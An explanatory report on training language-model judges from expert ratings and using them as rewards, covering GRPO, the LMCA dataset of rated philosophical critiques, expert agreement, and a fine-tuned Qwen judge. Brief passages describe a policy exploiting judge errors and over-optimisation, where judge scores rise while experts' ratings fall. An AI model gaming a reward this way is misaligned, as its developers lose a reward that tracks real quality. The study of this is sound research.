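# Using expert-trained LLM judges to pass human judgement into model training

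## How expert ratings become a training signal

An expert-trained judge is a language model trained on ratings from subject specialists to score the writing of other language models. Developers use these judges because training requires a score for every answer the model writes, often hundreds of thousands of them, and no panel of doctors, philosophers or financial analysts can read that many. The judge scores the answers in the panel's place, so the quality of the training is limited by how closely its scores match those the panel would give.

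A language model is a program that continues text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picking one, and repeating. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers first set by having the program predict a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, developers adjust the parameters using a smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers, so that those answers become more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead, something scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable and answers like the low-scoring ones less so. The score is called the reward, and the model being trained is called the policy.

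### Why experts are the bottleneck

Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, for example by comparing a maths result with the known solution or running a program's tests. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) lists proofs, partial credit, open-ended answers and "most of alignment" (the work of making AI systems behave as people intend) as falling outside this category. For those tasks practitioners use learned scores, which are fragile.

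*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) presents expert ratings of arguments about conceptual questions. A question is conceptual in this sense if nobody can realistically find out the true answer and no widely accepted method would settle it, but people can still make progress by arguing, as with whether humans have free will. The experts rate arguments rather than conclusions because both sides of a philosophical dispute often accept that a given objection matters.

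One of their items shows what the expert adds. It is a short argument meant to derive an "ought" from an "is". The first premise is that "Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline" is one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, the second is that all of her beliefs are true, and the conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Two critiques of the argument open with the same sentence. One wrongly places the hidden "ought" in the first premise, which only reports what someone believes. The other correctly places it in the second premise, since calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs too. Three raters gave the mistaken critique overall marks of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, and the sound one 0.95, 1 and 1. Cooper and colleagues also prompted Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, to grade the mistaken critique, and it gave 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness.

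An expert takes 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short item. The dataset holds 951 rated critiques and 1,458 ratings by six people, one of whom, Emery Cooper, supplied 946. Even if every item were short, the ratings would have taken roughly 120 to 365 hours of reading.

A training run can need far more ratings than human experts have time to give. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) measured how far a model improves if the expert scores every output directly, using up to on the order of 100,000 scored outputs. This was possible only because a stronger language model scored the outputs in the expert's place. At 5 to 15 minutes an item, a human would need about 8,000 to 25,000 hours to score 100,000 outputs, or roughly 4 to 12 years of full-time work. Hiring more people helps less than it would for other rating work, because on many of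 these subjects only a small group is competent to rate.

### The pipeline

The standard arrangement spends the experts' hours once, on a small sample, and has a machine extend their judgement to the rest:

1. Experts rate a few hundred or a few thousand outputs. The developers keep some of these back as held-out data, for testing only.
2. The developers fit a judge to the remaining ratings and compare its scores with the experts' on the held-out items.
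3. The policy writes many new answers, usually several to each prompt.
4. The judge scores every one.
5. A training algorithm updates the policy's parameters from the scores, and the updated policy writes the next batch.

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, ran a version of this at the asset manager Vanguard. They trained a model to rewrite users' questions into better search queries. Experts graded roughly 100 pairs of question and rewrite as 0, 1 or 2, based on whether the documents the rewrite retrieved answered the question, and explained each grade. The team condensed the explanations into a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria covering whether the rewrite keeps the user's intent, keeps names and figures, is specific and is well formed. A language model with fixed parameters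 then graded new rewrites against the rubric, and the team blended its score with an automatic measure of retrieval quality. About 100 human judgements thus shaped the reward for a training set of 79,000 questions, with eight rewrites sampled per question.

That design puts the experts' knowledge in the judge's instructions, but fine-tuning can also put it in the judge's parameters. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a post that builds on Cooper and colleagues' ratings, does this with an open model, Qwen 3.6-27B. The developers ask the model to rate a critique with one digit from 0 to 9. They calculate the score by averaging the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. They then fine-tune the model on a few hundred rated critiques (343 in one split of the data).

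The target in that fine-tuning is a bell curve centred on the expert's rating. A single number would be a poor target, because a model could average 5 by putting half its probability on 1 and half on 9, which is useless as a judgement. The curve also penalises a near miss less than a wild one, which suits uncertain ratings. Nobody in that project has yet trained a policy on the judge. The post calls this the natural next step and predicts that the policy will find ways to exploit the judge's errors.

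A rating records little of what an expert thinks, so some developers also train the judge on written reasoning. Ye and Benton fine-tuned theirs on the expert's full written assessments. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), on story writing, started from pairs of stories that people had compared. A larger model wrote out its reasoning and a verdict for each pair, and the developers kept only the examples where the verdict matched the human label and stayed the same when the two stories swapped places. They trained the judge on those examples and used the judge to train the story model. Judges that reason at length cost more to run. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the strongest ones write many long critiques of each answer, which account for a large share of the cost of every training step.

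### From a score to an update

Suppose the policy writes four answers to one prompt and the judge scores them 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Developers can use these scores in several ways.

The most common algorithm in the recent work is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares each answer with its siblings. The algorithm averages the rewards of all the answers to a prompt and subtracts that average from each one. The remainder is the answer's advantage. Answers with a positive advantage become more probable, answers with a negative one less probable, and the size of the push follows the size of the advantage. In its plainest form the update for one prompt is

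$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left(r_i - \bar{r}\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here x is the prompt, G is the number of answers, y_i is one answer, r_i is its reward and r̄ is the group's average reward. π_θ(y_i | x) is the probability that the policy with parameters θ produces y_i, and moving the parameters in the direction of the last factor raises that probability.

The four scores average 0.6, so the advantages are +0.3, 0, −0.1 and −0.2. Training pushes the policy towards the best answer and away from the two worst. The answer with an advantage of 0 doesn't push the policy either way.

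Only differences between scores within the group matter. If the judge had taken 0.2 off every score, the advantages would be identical, so a judge can be harsh or lenient about a whole prompt without affecting training. But an error on a single answer changes every advantage in the group. If the judge had raised the weakest answer from 0.4 to 0.8, say because it was long, the average would be 0.7 and the advantages +0.2, −0.1, −0.2 and +0.1. Training would then reinforce the worst answer and suppress the second best.

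After subtracting the average, GRPO as DeepSeek published it also divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. For the four answers, the standard deviation is about 0.19, so the advantages become +1.60, 0, −0.53 and −1.07. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that several rival algorithms differ mainly in what they do with this divisor. Dr. GRPO drops it and only subtracts the average.

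Dividing rewards by their standard deviation can amplify a judge's noise. Suppose a slightly noisy judge gives four equally good answers 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48. The division turns these scores into +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, which push the policy nearly as strongly as the real difference in quality did. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same inflation for questions with checkable answers that the policy gets almost always right or almost always wrong. Averaging repeated scores reduces the noise. Ye and Benton had their prompted judge score each story six times and each research plan three times.

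When all the scores in a group are equal, the policy can learn nothing from them, whichever version a developer uses. This is a serious problem for pass-or-fail rewards. Bansal and colleagues calculate that if the policy succeeds on a prompt one time in ten and writes eight answers, there is a 43 per cent chance that all eight get the same mark, nearly always a fail. A graded score will usually still separate a near miss from a hopeless attempt, which is their main argument for having experts grade by degrees. GRPO also limits how far the policy can exploit the judge's mistakes, by penalising large drift from a reference copy of the model and capping the size of each update.

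Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses only the order of the judge's scores. It trains on preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt with the better one labelled. A developer could pair the answer that scored 0.9 with the one that scored 0.4, and DPO would raise the probability of the first relative to the second. It would treat a pair scored 0.9 and 0.6 the same way, so the judge only needs to get the order right.

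A cruder option is best-of-n selection. The policy writes n answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, here the one scored 0.9, and fine-tunes the policy on it as if a person had written it. *DeepSeekMath* calls the same procedure rejection sampling fine-tuning, but uses a correctness check in place of the judge.

In *DeepSeekMath*'s comparison, DPO and plain rejection sampling both use answers written before training began, while GRPO samples new answers from the policy as it changes. The judge in a GRPO run must therefore score text that looks less and less like the answers the experts rated. At some point the judge's scores may keep rising while the experts' own ratings would fall, which researchers call over-optimisation.

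### Where human judgement enters

Experts affect the result at up to three points. The ratings are the obvious one.

Rubrics can also carry expert judgement into training, though how much expertise they contain varies a great deal. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* describes HealthBench, a test of medical conversations for which physicians wrote a separate rubric for every conversation. Other projects have a language model write the rubrics from a reference answer, so the expert contributes only what the reference answer contains.

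Developers can check a judge against experts both before and during training. Bansal and colleagues compared their judge's scores with the experts' grades before training. They held back the grades but used the same pairs whose explanations had gone into the rubric, so agreement is weaker evidence than it would be on fresh pairs. Ye and Benton checked during training. In the version of their method that steers the judge by its prompt, they stopped after every 50 updates and collected about 100 expert scores on new outputs. If the expert's score had dropped by a standard deviation or more, they gathered fresh feedback and revised the judge. These checks and choosing between candidate judges used most of their expert samples, so a budget that covers only the initial ratings is probably too small.

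### How the method developed

Training models on expert ratings grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ye and Benton credit the loop of training, collecting new feedback and training again to work that began with Christiano and colleagues in 2017. According to Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Ouyang and colleagues had shown by 2022 that RLHF worked for language models. People compare two answers, and developers train a reward model, a network that outputs a single number, to score the preferred answer higher. In the usual fit, the gap between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person would prefer one answer to the other. Nothing ties the scores for one prompt to those for another.

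In 2022, Constitutional AI replaced many of the human labels with feedback from a model, based on a written list of principles, or constitution. Developers could now change the standard by editing that list, without collecting preferences again. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats such a constitution as the general case and a rubric for a particular prompt as one instance of it.

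From 2025, researchers used rubrics to train models as well as test them. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), by Gunjal and colleagues, used about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts, each with its own checklist of 7 to 20 criteria. Language models wrote the checklists, a smaller model scored responses against them, and the resulting scores served as rewards for training with GRPO.

Judges that reason appeared over the same period. Developers first prompted models to judge and then fine-tuned them as judges, according to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026). They later began training judges with reinforcement learning. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave a reason for this change in *JudgeLRM*, where they found that fine-tuning helped judges least on the kinds of comparison that required the most reasoning.

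### Expert-trained, crowd-trained and merely prompted judges

A developer can use any capable language model as a judge. This is inexpensive, and the model's judgements often agree well with ordinary people's preferences, but they reflect a particular group of experts only through what the model learned in its general training. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent agreement between researchers. That gap between the model and the researchers is wide even after allowing for sampling error, which is about five points either way because the test has only 92 pairs. The researchers had also kept only judgements they felt strongly about.

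A crowd-trained reward model learns from the ratings of many people with no special knowledge. Wolfe's *Finetuning LLM Judges for Evaluation* describes an early judge fine-tuned on 20,000 public votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare the answers of two models. Training made the judge much more accurate and much less likely to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Votes like these suit qualities that any reader can assess, such as helpfulness or tone.

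Non-expert labels suit specialist work badly, as the AI company Thinking Machines found when it tried to teach a model the judgement of professional investors. It first trained models on labels bought from non-experts, and the models performed poorly. When staff read the models' reasoning, they found that the labels were often wrong. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes the company's remedy of sending only the contested examples to experts.

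An expert-trained judge differs from the other two in whose judgement it was built to reproduce, and it may have the same architecture and size. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, the same Qwen model served as both the prompted judge and the starting point for the trained one. Before training, it often gave high marks to critiques that the expert considered nearly worthless, especially when another model had written them. A policy under training is also a model writing critiques, so the prompted judge would have rewarded it for bad ones.

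## What experts' ratings record and how far experts agree

What an expert-trained judge learns depends on the rules the experts followed and on how often two experts would mark the same answer differently. The dataset of rated arguments by Cooper and colleagues, now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), is useful for studying both. Its raters wrote out their rules at length, scored many of the same items separately, and kept their original marks when they later changed their minds.

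### What the raters score

Each item in LMCA pairs a position text with a critique that argues against it. In the 2025 edition, most positions came from books, magazines, blogs, online forums and students' philosophy essays, and language models wrote about half of the critiques. The topics include ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions.

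Centrality measures how much the position would weaken if the claims under attack turned out false. Strength measures how far the critique refutes those claims. Raters treat both as changes in belief. Suppose a position holds that X and Y each have an independent 50 per cent chance of being true, and that either one would establish Z, so Z is 75 per cent likely. A critique that attacks only X has a centrality of about a third, because disproving X would cut the probability of Z from 75 to 50 per cent. If the critique makes X half as likely as before, its strength is 0.5. Multiplying the two gives about 0.17, the proportion by which the critique should lower the confidence of a reader who initially found the position convincing.

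Correctness is the share of the critique's claims that are true, including claims the argument doesn't depend on. Clarity is how well a careful reader can tell what the critique means. Dead weight is the share of the text that contributes nothing, and "single issue" records whether the critique keeps to one point. Raters set the overall mark by multiplying centrality by strength, then adjusting for insight, precision and errors. A complete refutation in a muddled text full of errors might get only 0.5.

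The two critiques of the is/ought argument, about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, received these marks from Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and Chi Nguyen, in that order:

| Dimension | Critique that blames the first premise (mistaken) | Critique that blames the second premise (sound) |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Strength | 0, 0, 0.1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Correctness | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
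| Clarity | 1, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 |
| Dead weight | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Single issue | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Overall | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.95, 1, 1 |

Both critiques are fully central, because the argument claims to reach an "ought" from purely factual premises and would fail if either premise already contained one. They differ only in strength and correctness. Claude Opus 4 gave the mistaken critique 0.9 overall, on the grounds that the first premise brings in an "ought" through the content of the belief. A judge that scored only for clear, focused writing would rate the two critiques about equally, so a pair like this tests whether a judge's scores also depend on the reasoning.

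Some of the rules are conventions that other philosophers might not choose. If a position is ambiguous, raters give most weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. They give no strength to an appeal to authority, such as pointing out that most philosophers reject dualism, or to a point so obvious that anyone defending the position would already have taken it into account. A judge trained on LMCA would learn these conventions along with the raters' philosophical judgement.

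### Why arguments may be easier to judge than conclusions

Cooper and colleagues argue for rating arguments rather than conclusions. They say that on philosophical questions, people find arguments easier to evaluate than conclusions, and easier still when the surrounding debate is laid out. Judging one dimension at a time sometimes helps too, and evaluating arguments helps people make progress on the conclusions.

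In their illustration of the first part, Alice proposes utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences for overall wellbeing. Bob might object that our intuitions about trolley problems seem to depend on more than consequences, or that the theory breaks down when the amounts of wellbeing are infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that the trolley objection is closer to the theory's core and that the infinity objection is harder to answer. They can also agree that the infinity objection hardly matters if Alice said she was talking only about finite cases.

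The rating work gives this some support. In one case, raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was right still largely agreed on its strength. But a proper test of "easier" would have the same people rate both arguments and conclusions and compare how spread out the ratings were. Cooper and colleagues compare the raters only on arguments.

The raters did not always agree on how much philosophical background to assume when judging a critique. For example, one position holds that choosing a deaf embryo in IVF is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique replies with a person-affecting view, on which an act is wrong only if it is worse for some particular person. Many people find that view attractive at first, so the critique looks fairly strong, but it looks weaker to a rater who has in mind the standard objections to person-affecting views. If the position text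 had set out those objections, the raters would not have had to decide whether to assume them.

The third part was less successful, at least for the two most important dimensions, centrality and strength. Approval voting lets people vote for as many candidates as they like, and one critique argues that it still pushes voters into strategic thinking. Cooper gave this critique 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while Lukas Finnveden gave it 0.34 and 0.94. Despite these differences, they agreed closely on how much damage the critique does. The products of their two scores are 0.34 and 0.32, and both gave an overall mark of 0.35. This happened so often that the team stopped trying to settle centrality and strength separately and now compares only the product.

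Splitting up a judgement has had similarly mixed results with lawyers. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), legal experts first scored whole answers on a five-point scale, then scored the same kind of material one small piece at a time. Agreement on correctness rose by 11 per cent on average, but agreement on relevance stayed low, which the paper attributes to relevance being inherently subjective.

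The only support Cooper and colleagues offer for the fourth part is that people use arguments to reach conclusions. The ratings can't test this part, because there is no answer to check against. Someone could judge every objection to utilitarianism well and still not know how to combine them into a conclusion.

The paper also acknowledges that ratings of arguments sometimes do depend on conclusions. If a position rests entirely on a disputed claim, such as that God exists, and a critique simply denies it, rating the critique's strength and correctness amounts to judging the claim itself. Intuition pumps, invented examples meant to draw out the reader's intuitions, raise the same problem. One position holds that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. Its critic imagines one person born without legs and another whose government removes their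 legs at birth, and finds it odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Cooper gave this critique 0.35 overall, while Alexander Kastner and Nguyen gave it 0.70 and Oesterheld 0.78. Whether the example seems convincing depends a good deal on what the reader already thinks about freedom.

Differences in intuition caused far less disagreement than differences over what a text meant. Cooper and colleagues note that a different set of raters might have produced a different result. That seems a serious qualification, because four of the six raters in the 2025 edition were co-authors of the paper. A panel drawn from rival schools of philosophy might well split more often on intuitions.

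### Scoring a model against the experts

To compare a model's marks with an expert's, Cooper and colleagues use a measure they call the weighted pairwise ranking error. For each position, take every pair of critiques to which the expert gave different overall marks, and check whether the model put them in the same order. If it did, the loss on that pair is zero. If it reversed them, the loss is the difference between the expert's two marks, and if it gave them equal marks, the loss is half that difference. The error for the position is the average over its pairs:

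$$L = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}(r_i - r_j)\,e_{ij}$$

P is the set of pairs, r_i is the expert's mark for the better critique in a pair, and r_j is the mark for the worse one. e_ij is 0 if the model agrees with the expert's order, ½ if it ties the two critiques, and 1 if it reverses the order.

Suppose an expert rates three critiques 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and the model rates them 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2. The model orders two of the three pairs correctly but reverses the first and second critiques, which the expert rated 0.5 apart. Its error is that gap divided by the number of pairs, 0.5/3, or 0.167. Random guessing would reverse each pair half the time, giving an average error of half of (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.3)/3, or 0.267. To score a model on the dataset, the team averages the model's error over all the positions.

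The weighting keeps trivial disagreements from counting for much. If an expert gave two critiques 0.45 and 0.43, the penalty for reversing them is only 0.02, which is reasonable because the expert might have reversed them on another day. Comparing order also avoids a problem with measures of absolute distance, which can favour a judge that gives every critique about the same mark. By mean squared error, only a few of the leading models of 2025 did better than a program that gave every critique the dataset's average overall mark, a little above 0.3.

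Across 856 pairs in the 2025 edition, random guessing had an error of 0.173, while OpenAI's GPT-5, the best model tested, had an error of 0.080. The measure ignores how far apart the model places two critiques, so a model that puts a worthless critique just above a good one gets the same penalty as one that puts it far above. A training algorithm such as GRPO would respond very differently to those two mistakes.

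### How closely the raters agree

To compare raters with each other, Cooper and colleagues mostly use a second measure, a loss that takes a weighted average of the gaps between two sets of marks. The overall mark has half the weight, the product of centrality and strength has a fifth, and the other dimensions share the rest. If the rater found a critique too unclear to follow, only the clarity and overall marks count.

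Measured against Cooper's first ratings in the 2025 edition, the other raters came closer than GPT-5 did:

| Rater compared with Cooper | Critiques both rated | Rater's loss | GPT-5's loss on the same critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

The model's loss was about 1.3 to 1.5 times a human's, though for Kastner the confidence intervals overlap. The gap may also be larger than on randomly chosen arguments, because the team added model-written critiques that its best judges had disagreed on or wrongly rated highly.

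The team then ran a stricter test on 52 critiques of 19 positions. Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner rated all 52 critiques, Lukas Gloor rated 43 and Finnveden rated 23. None of them saw the others' marks while rating. Afterwards they discussed their differences for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and also in writing. Their instructions were to change a mark only in response to an argument about the critique, not just because others disagreed.

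Before the discussion, the raters' marks differed from the average of everyone's final marks by 0.081 to 0.127. Afterwards, they differed by 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5's marks differed from the same average by 0.169. This comparison somewhat favors the human raters, because the average includes their own final marks but not GPT-5's. Still, in most cases where raters had disagreed widely, they ended up within 0.3 of each other.

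Three disagreements stayed large. In the first, the raters still found each other's readings of the text implausible. The second was over the critique about the person born without legs. The third was over a critique of a proposal for ethnic quotas in housing. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live, and the raters gave it overall marks of 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. They could not agree on whether anyone proposing quotas would already have considered that point.

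Discussion removed mistakes that would otherwise have looked like differences of judgement. Large gaps on correctness, for example, often arose because someone had made a bad guess at the share of claims that were true. But when two raters gave strength ratings between about 0.2 and 0.8 that were less than 0.3 apart, there was sometimes no concrete reason for the difference. A developer who trains a judge to reproduce every such gap is partly training it on noise.

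Discussion on this scale also takes a lot of time. Even if only the four raters who scored everything had attended the meetings, they would have spent a combined 28 hours or more discussing 52 critiques, on top of the time spent rating them.

### What it means to have one main rater

Cooper rated nearly every critique in the 2025 edition, while Oesterheld, the next most active rater, rated 211. A judge fitted to these ratings learns mostly Cooper's judgement, with other raters providing a check on some critiques.

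A single rater applies the same scale and reads the rules the same way throughout. If several people had each rated a different part of the dataset, some of the variation in the marks would reflect how harsh each rater was, and the judge could not distinguish this from differences in the quality of the critiques.

The drawback is that one person's slips and minority opinions become part of the target. In the test on 52 critiques, Cooper's first ratings differed from the final average by 0.123. She then rechecked most of them before the discussion, with the best model judges' ratings available, and the difference fell by over a third, to 0.077. She thought the rechecking itself had helped much more than the models' ratings. This suggests that first ratings contain a good deal of error that more time would remove.

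Rechecking doesn't help when the rater holds an unusual view. Cooper gave the critique about the person born without legs a mark of 0.35, while the average of the four was 0.63. A judge trained only on her mark would learn the view of the one rater who was unimpressed.

All the raters scored critiques without being told who had written them, but they could often tell when the author was a language model. Model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, and long critiques by the team are almost always strong. A judge could therefore do fairly well by recognising the writing style.

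### The 2026 edition and its ceiling

The 2025 edition had 442 positions, 951 critiques and 1,458 ratings. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger edition, released in August 2026, with 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques. There are only 679 more ratings than critiques, so at least 782 critiques, over half, have just one rating.

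The score has also changed. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks, a model's LMCA score is now the correlation between its overall marks and the experts' average overall marks, multiplied by 100. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of marks rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means neither helps to predict the other. Most critiques have only one expert's mark, which is used as the average.

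Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between raters that the best possible judge would score about 85. A simple model explains why this ceiling is below 100. Suppose each expert's mark is the real merit of the critique plus that expert's own random error. Even a judge that marked every critique at its real merit would differ from each expert by that expert's error. If two experts' marks correlate at 0.72, this ideal judge's marks would correlate with either expert's at the square root of 0.72, or about 0.85. The ceiling can therefore be higher than the correlation between two experts.

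In practice, much of an expert's error isn't random, so a judge fine-tuned on one rater's marks could learn that rater's habits. It might then score above 85 without judging arguments any better. A score at the ceiling also wouldn't show that the judge is right where all the raters make the same mistake.

The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines three tests. LMCA makes up 60 per cent of it, and 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory make up 20 per cent. The other 20 per cent is ACCoRD, which checks whether a model's stated probabilities and preferences are consistent, for instance whether it ever rates "A and B" as more likely than A alone. Perfect or near-perfect scores are possible on the decision theory questions and ACCoRD, but the ceiling for LMCA is about 85, so the ceiling for the whole index is about 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100, or 91.

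As of 10 August 2026, the highest score on the index was 73.6 (±2.1), by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate from that trend that models will begin to reach the LMCA ceiling around mid-2027. After that, a higher LMCA score would be only weak evidence that a model judges better, unless the team adds harder arguments or more careful ratings.

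### How doctors and lawyers compare

Doctors and lawyers can often grade against a reference answer or an accepted standard, which philosophers usually lack. Even so, agreement among doctors and among lawyers is far from complete, and it depends heavily on what they are judging. Studies usually report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

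In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), physicians decided whether answers met specific written criteria. Each physician's decisions were compared with a reference built from their colleagues' decisions, and the average kappa was 0.81. On criteria about applying evidence, individual physicians' kappas were lower, from 0.48 to 0.69, though the paper notes that its estimates for single stages of the reasoning are imprecise. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians marked answers right or wrong with an average kappa of 0.61. The same physicians barely agreed on how difficult the questions were, with a Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, of 0.21.

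Two statistics on the same ratings can also differ widely. Three legal experts in *LEXam* (2025) rated 50 exam answers from 0 to 10. Their marks correlated at 0.70, but their weighted kappa, which penalises larger gaps more heavily, was only 0.49. Weighted kappa counts differences in harshness between markers as disagreement and correlation does not, so the experts probably agreed more on which answers were better than on what marks they deserved. GRPO needs agreement only on which answers are better, because it subtracts the average score for each prompt.

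Averaging experts' marks can hide a real dispute. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), six legal experts judged how well excerpts of technical documentation complied with the EU's AI Act. Three of them reviewed each excerpt, and the team's alpha was 0.65. One excerpt, about a credit-scoring system, received marks of 1, 5 and 5. The average is 3.7, which none of the three gave or would necessarily defend. How training handles such disagreements matters most on contested subjects.

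Averaging experts' marks can make a model judge seem to agree with experts better than they agree with each other. On replies offering emotional support, the two experts in *What Users Cannot See* (2026) had a kappa of only 0.40 with each other on one of three qualities, while two model judges reached 0.63 and 0.65 against the average of the experts' marks. The paper warns that this does not show the judges beat the experts, because averaging removes some of each expert's individual variation and makes the target easier to match. *PRBench* (2025) avoided this problem by comparing each judge with each expert separately. On 101 professional tasks, the experts had a kappa of 0.59 with each other, and the better model judges averaged 0.60 with the experts. So on tasks with detailed written criteria, an untrained judge can already agree with an expert about as well as another expert does. Results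 vary by task. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), Claude agreed with physicians 82 per cent of the time on one set of cases, compared with 77 per cent between physicians, but no single model matched physicians on all five tasks.

Agreement between experts can also fall as the answers get better. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians wrote rubrics for ranking the notes produced by a clinical AI system, and the researchers used Kendall's tau to measure how similar the rankings were. Ignoring ties, tau equals 1 minus twice the share of pairs ranked in opposite orders, so it carries the same information as an unweighted version of LMCA's ranking error. In the first four experiments, the median tau between clinicians was 0.47 to 0.57, so they disagreed on roughly 22 to 27 per cent of pairs. In later experiments, after updates to the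 system, tau fell to between 0.38 and 0.43, and disagreement rose to about 29 to 31 per cent.

The paper attributes part of the fall to better notes, which left most scores bunched near the maximum. Reinforcement learning is also meant to improve a policy's answers. A ceiling measured on answers that experts rated before training may therefore be too high for the policy's later answers, when the judge has to rank good answers and the experts themselves would disagree on the order.

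## Tests of judges trained on expert ratings

A few hundred expert ratings can make an open model noticeably better at judging arguments it has never seen. The most direct evidence comes from *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, which fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B on LMCA ratings and compared its scores with the experts' on held-out critiques. It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from reading the arguments better and how much from recognising the kind of text that usually gets low marks.

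### Reading a rating from one digit

LMCA's standard test has a model reason in writing before it marks a critique. The marks vary between attempts, so the testers run each critique several times and average the results. Training a judge to reason this way by imitation would also require examples of good written reasoning. LMCA has little of this, because the raters left few comments with their marks, and writing out exemplary reasoning takes an expert much longer than marking a critique.

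The developers avoided both problems by computing the score as an average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If it gives 6 a probability of 50 per cent, 7 a probability of 30 per cent and 8 a probability of 20 per cent, the score is 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 8, or 6.7. This involves no sampling, so the score doesn't vary randomly between runs.

Before training, the developers used LMCA's ranking error, on which lower is better, to check how much accuracy a model loses by skipping the reasoning. Untrained Qwen had an error of 0.108 when it gave only the digit and 0.100 when it reasoned at length three times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.065 without reasoning and 0.050 with it. (Opus does not reveal its token probabilities, so the developers switched off its extended reasoning and averaged eight ratings from 0 to 99.) Reasoning cut Qwen's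 error by about 8 per cent and Opus's by 23 per cent. Giving only the digit loses little accuracy for a model of Qwen's ability, but it may lose more with stronger models.

The fine-tuning used a LoRA adapter, short for low-rank adaptation. A language model stores most of its parameters in large tables of numbers. LoRA leaves those tables frozen and learns a small correction to add to them:

$$W' = W + BA$$

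W is the frozen table, and B and A are two smaller tables whose product has the same shape as W. If W had 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it would hold 16 million numbers. With the developers' chosen rank of 16, B would have 4,000 rows and 16 columns, and A would have 16 rows and 4,000 columns. Training would then adjust only 128,000 numbers, less than 1 per cent as many as W holds. This reduces the computing resources needed for training and limits how far a few hundred examples can change the model.

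### Why the target is a bell curve

The bell curve that the judge trains on gives each of the ten digits a target probability.

Take the critique about the person born without legs, which Cooper marked 0.35. On a scale from 0 to 9 that mark becomes 0.35 × 9, or 3.15. The target for each digit k is then

$$q_k = \frac{e^{-(k-3.15)^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{j=0}^{9} e^{-(j-3.15)^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

where σ sets the width of the curve. The top of the fraction gives each digit a weight, and the bottom makes the ten probabilities add up to 1. With σ set to 1 to keep the arithmetic simple, the weights add up to 2.51 and the target looks like this:

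| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.007 | 0.099 | 0.516 | 0.989 | 0.697 | 0.181 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| Target probability | 0.3% | 4.0% | 20.6% | 39.5% | 27.8% | 7.2% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |

The average of this distribution is 3.15, so a judge that matched it exactly would return Cooper's 0.35. Training reduces the cross-entropy between the target and the judge's own probabilities p:

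$$L = -\sum_{k=0}^{9} q_k \ln p_k$$

This loss is lowest when the judge's probabilities equal the target, where it comes to 1.42.

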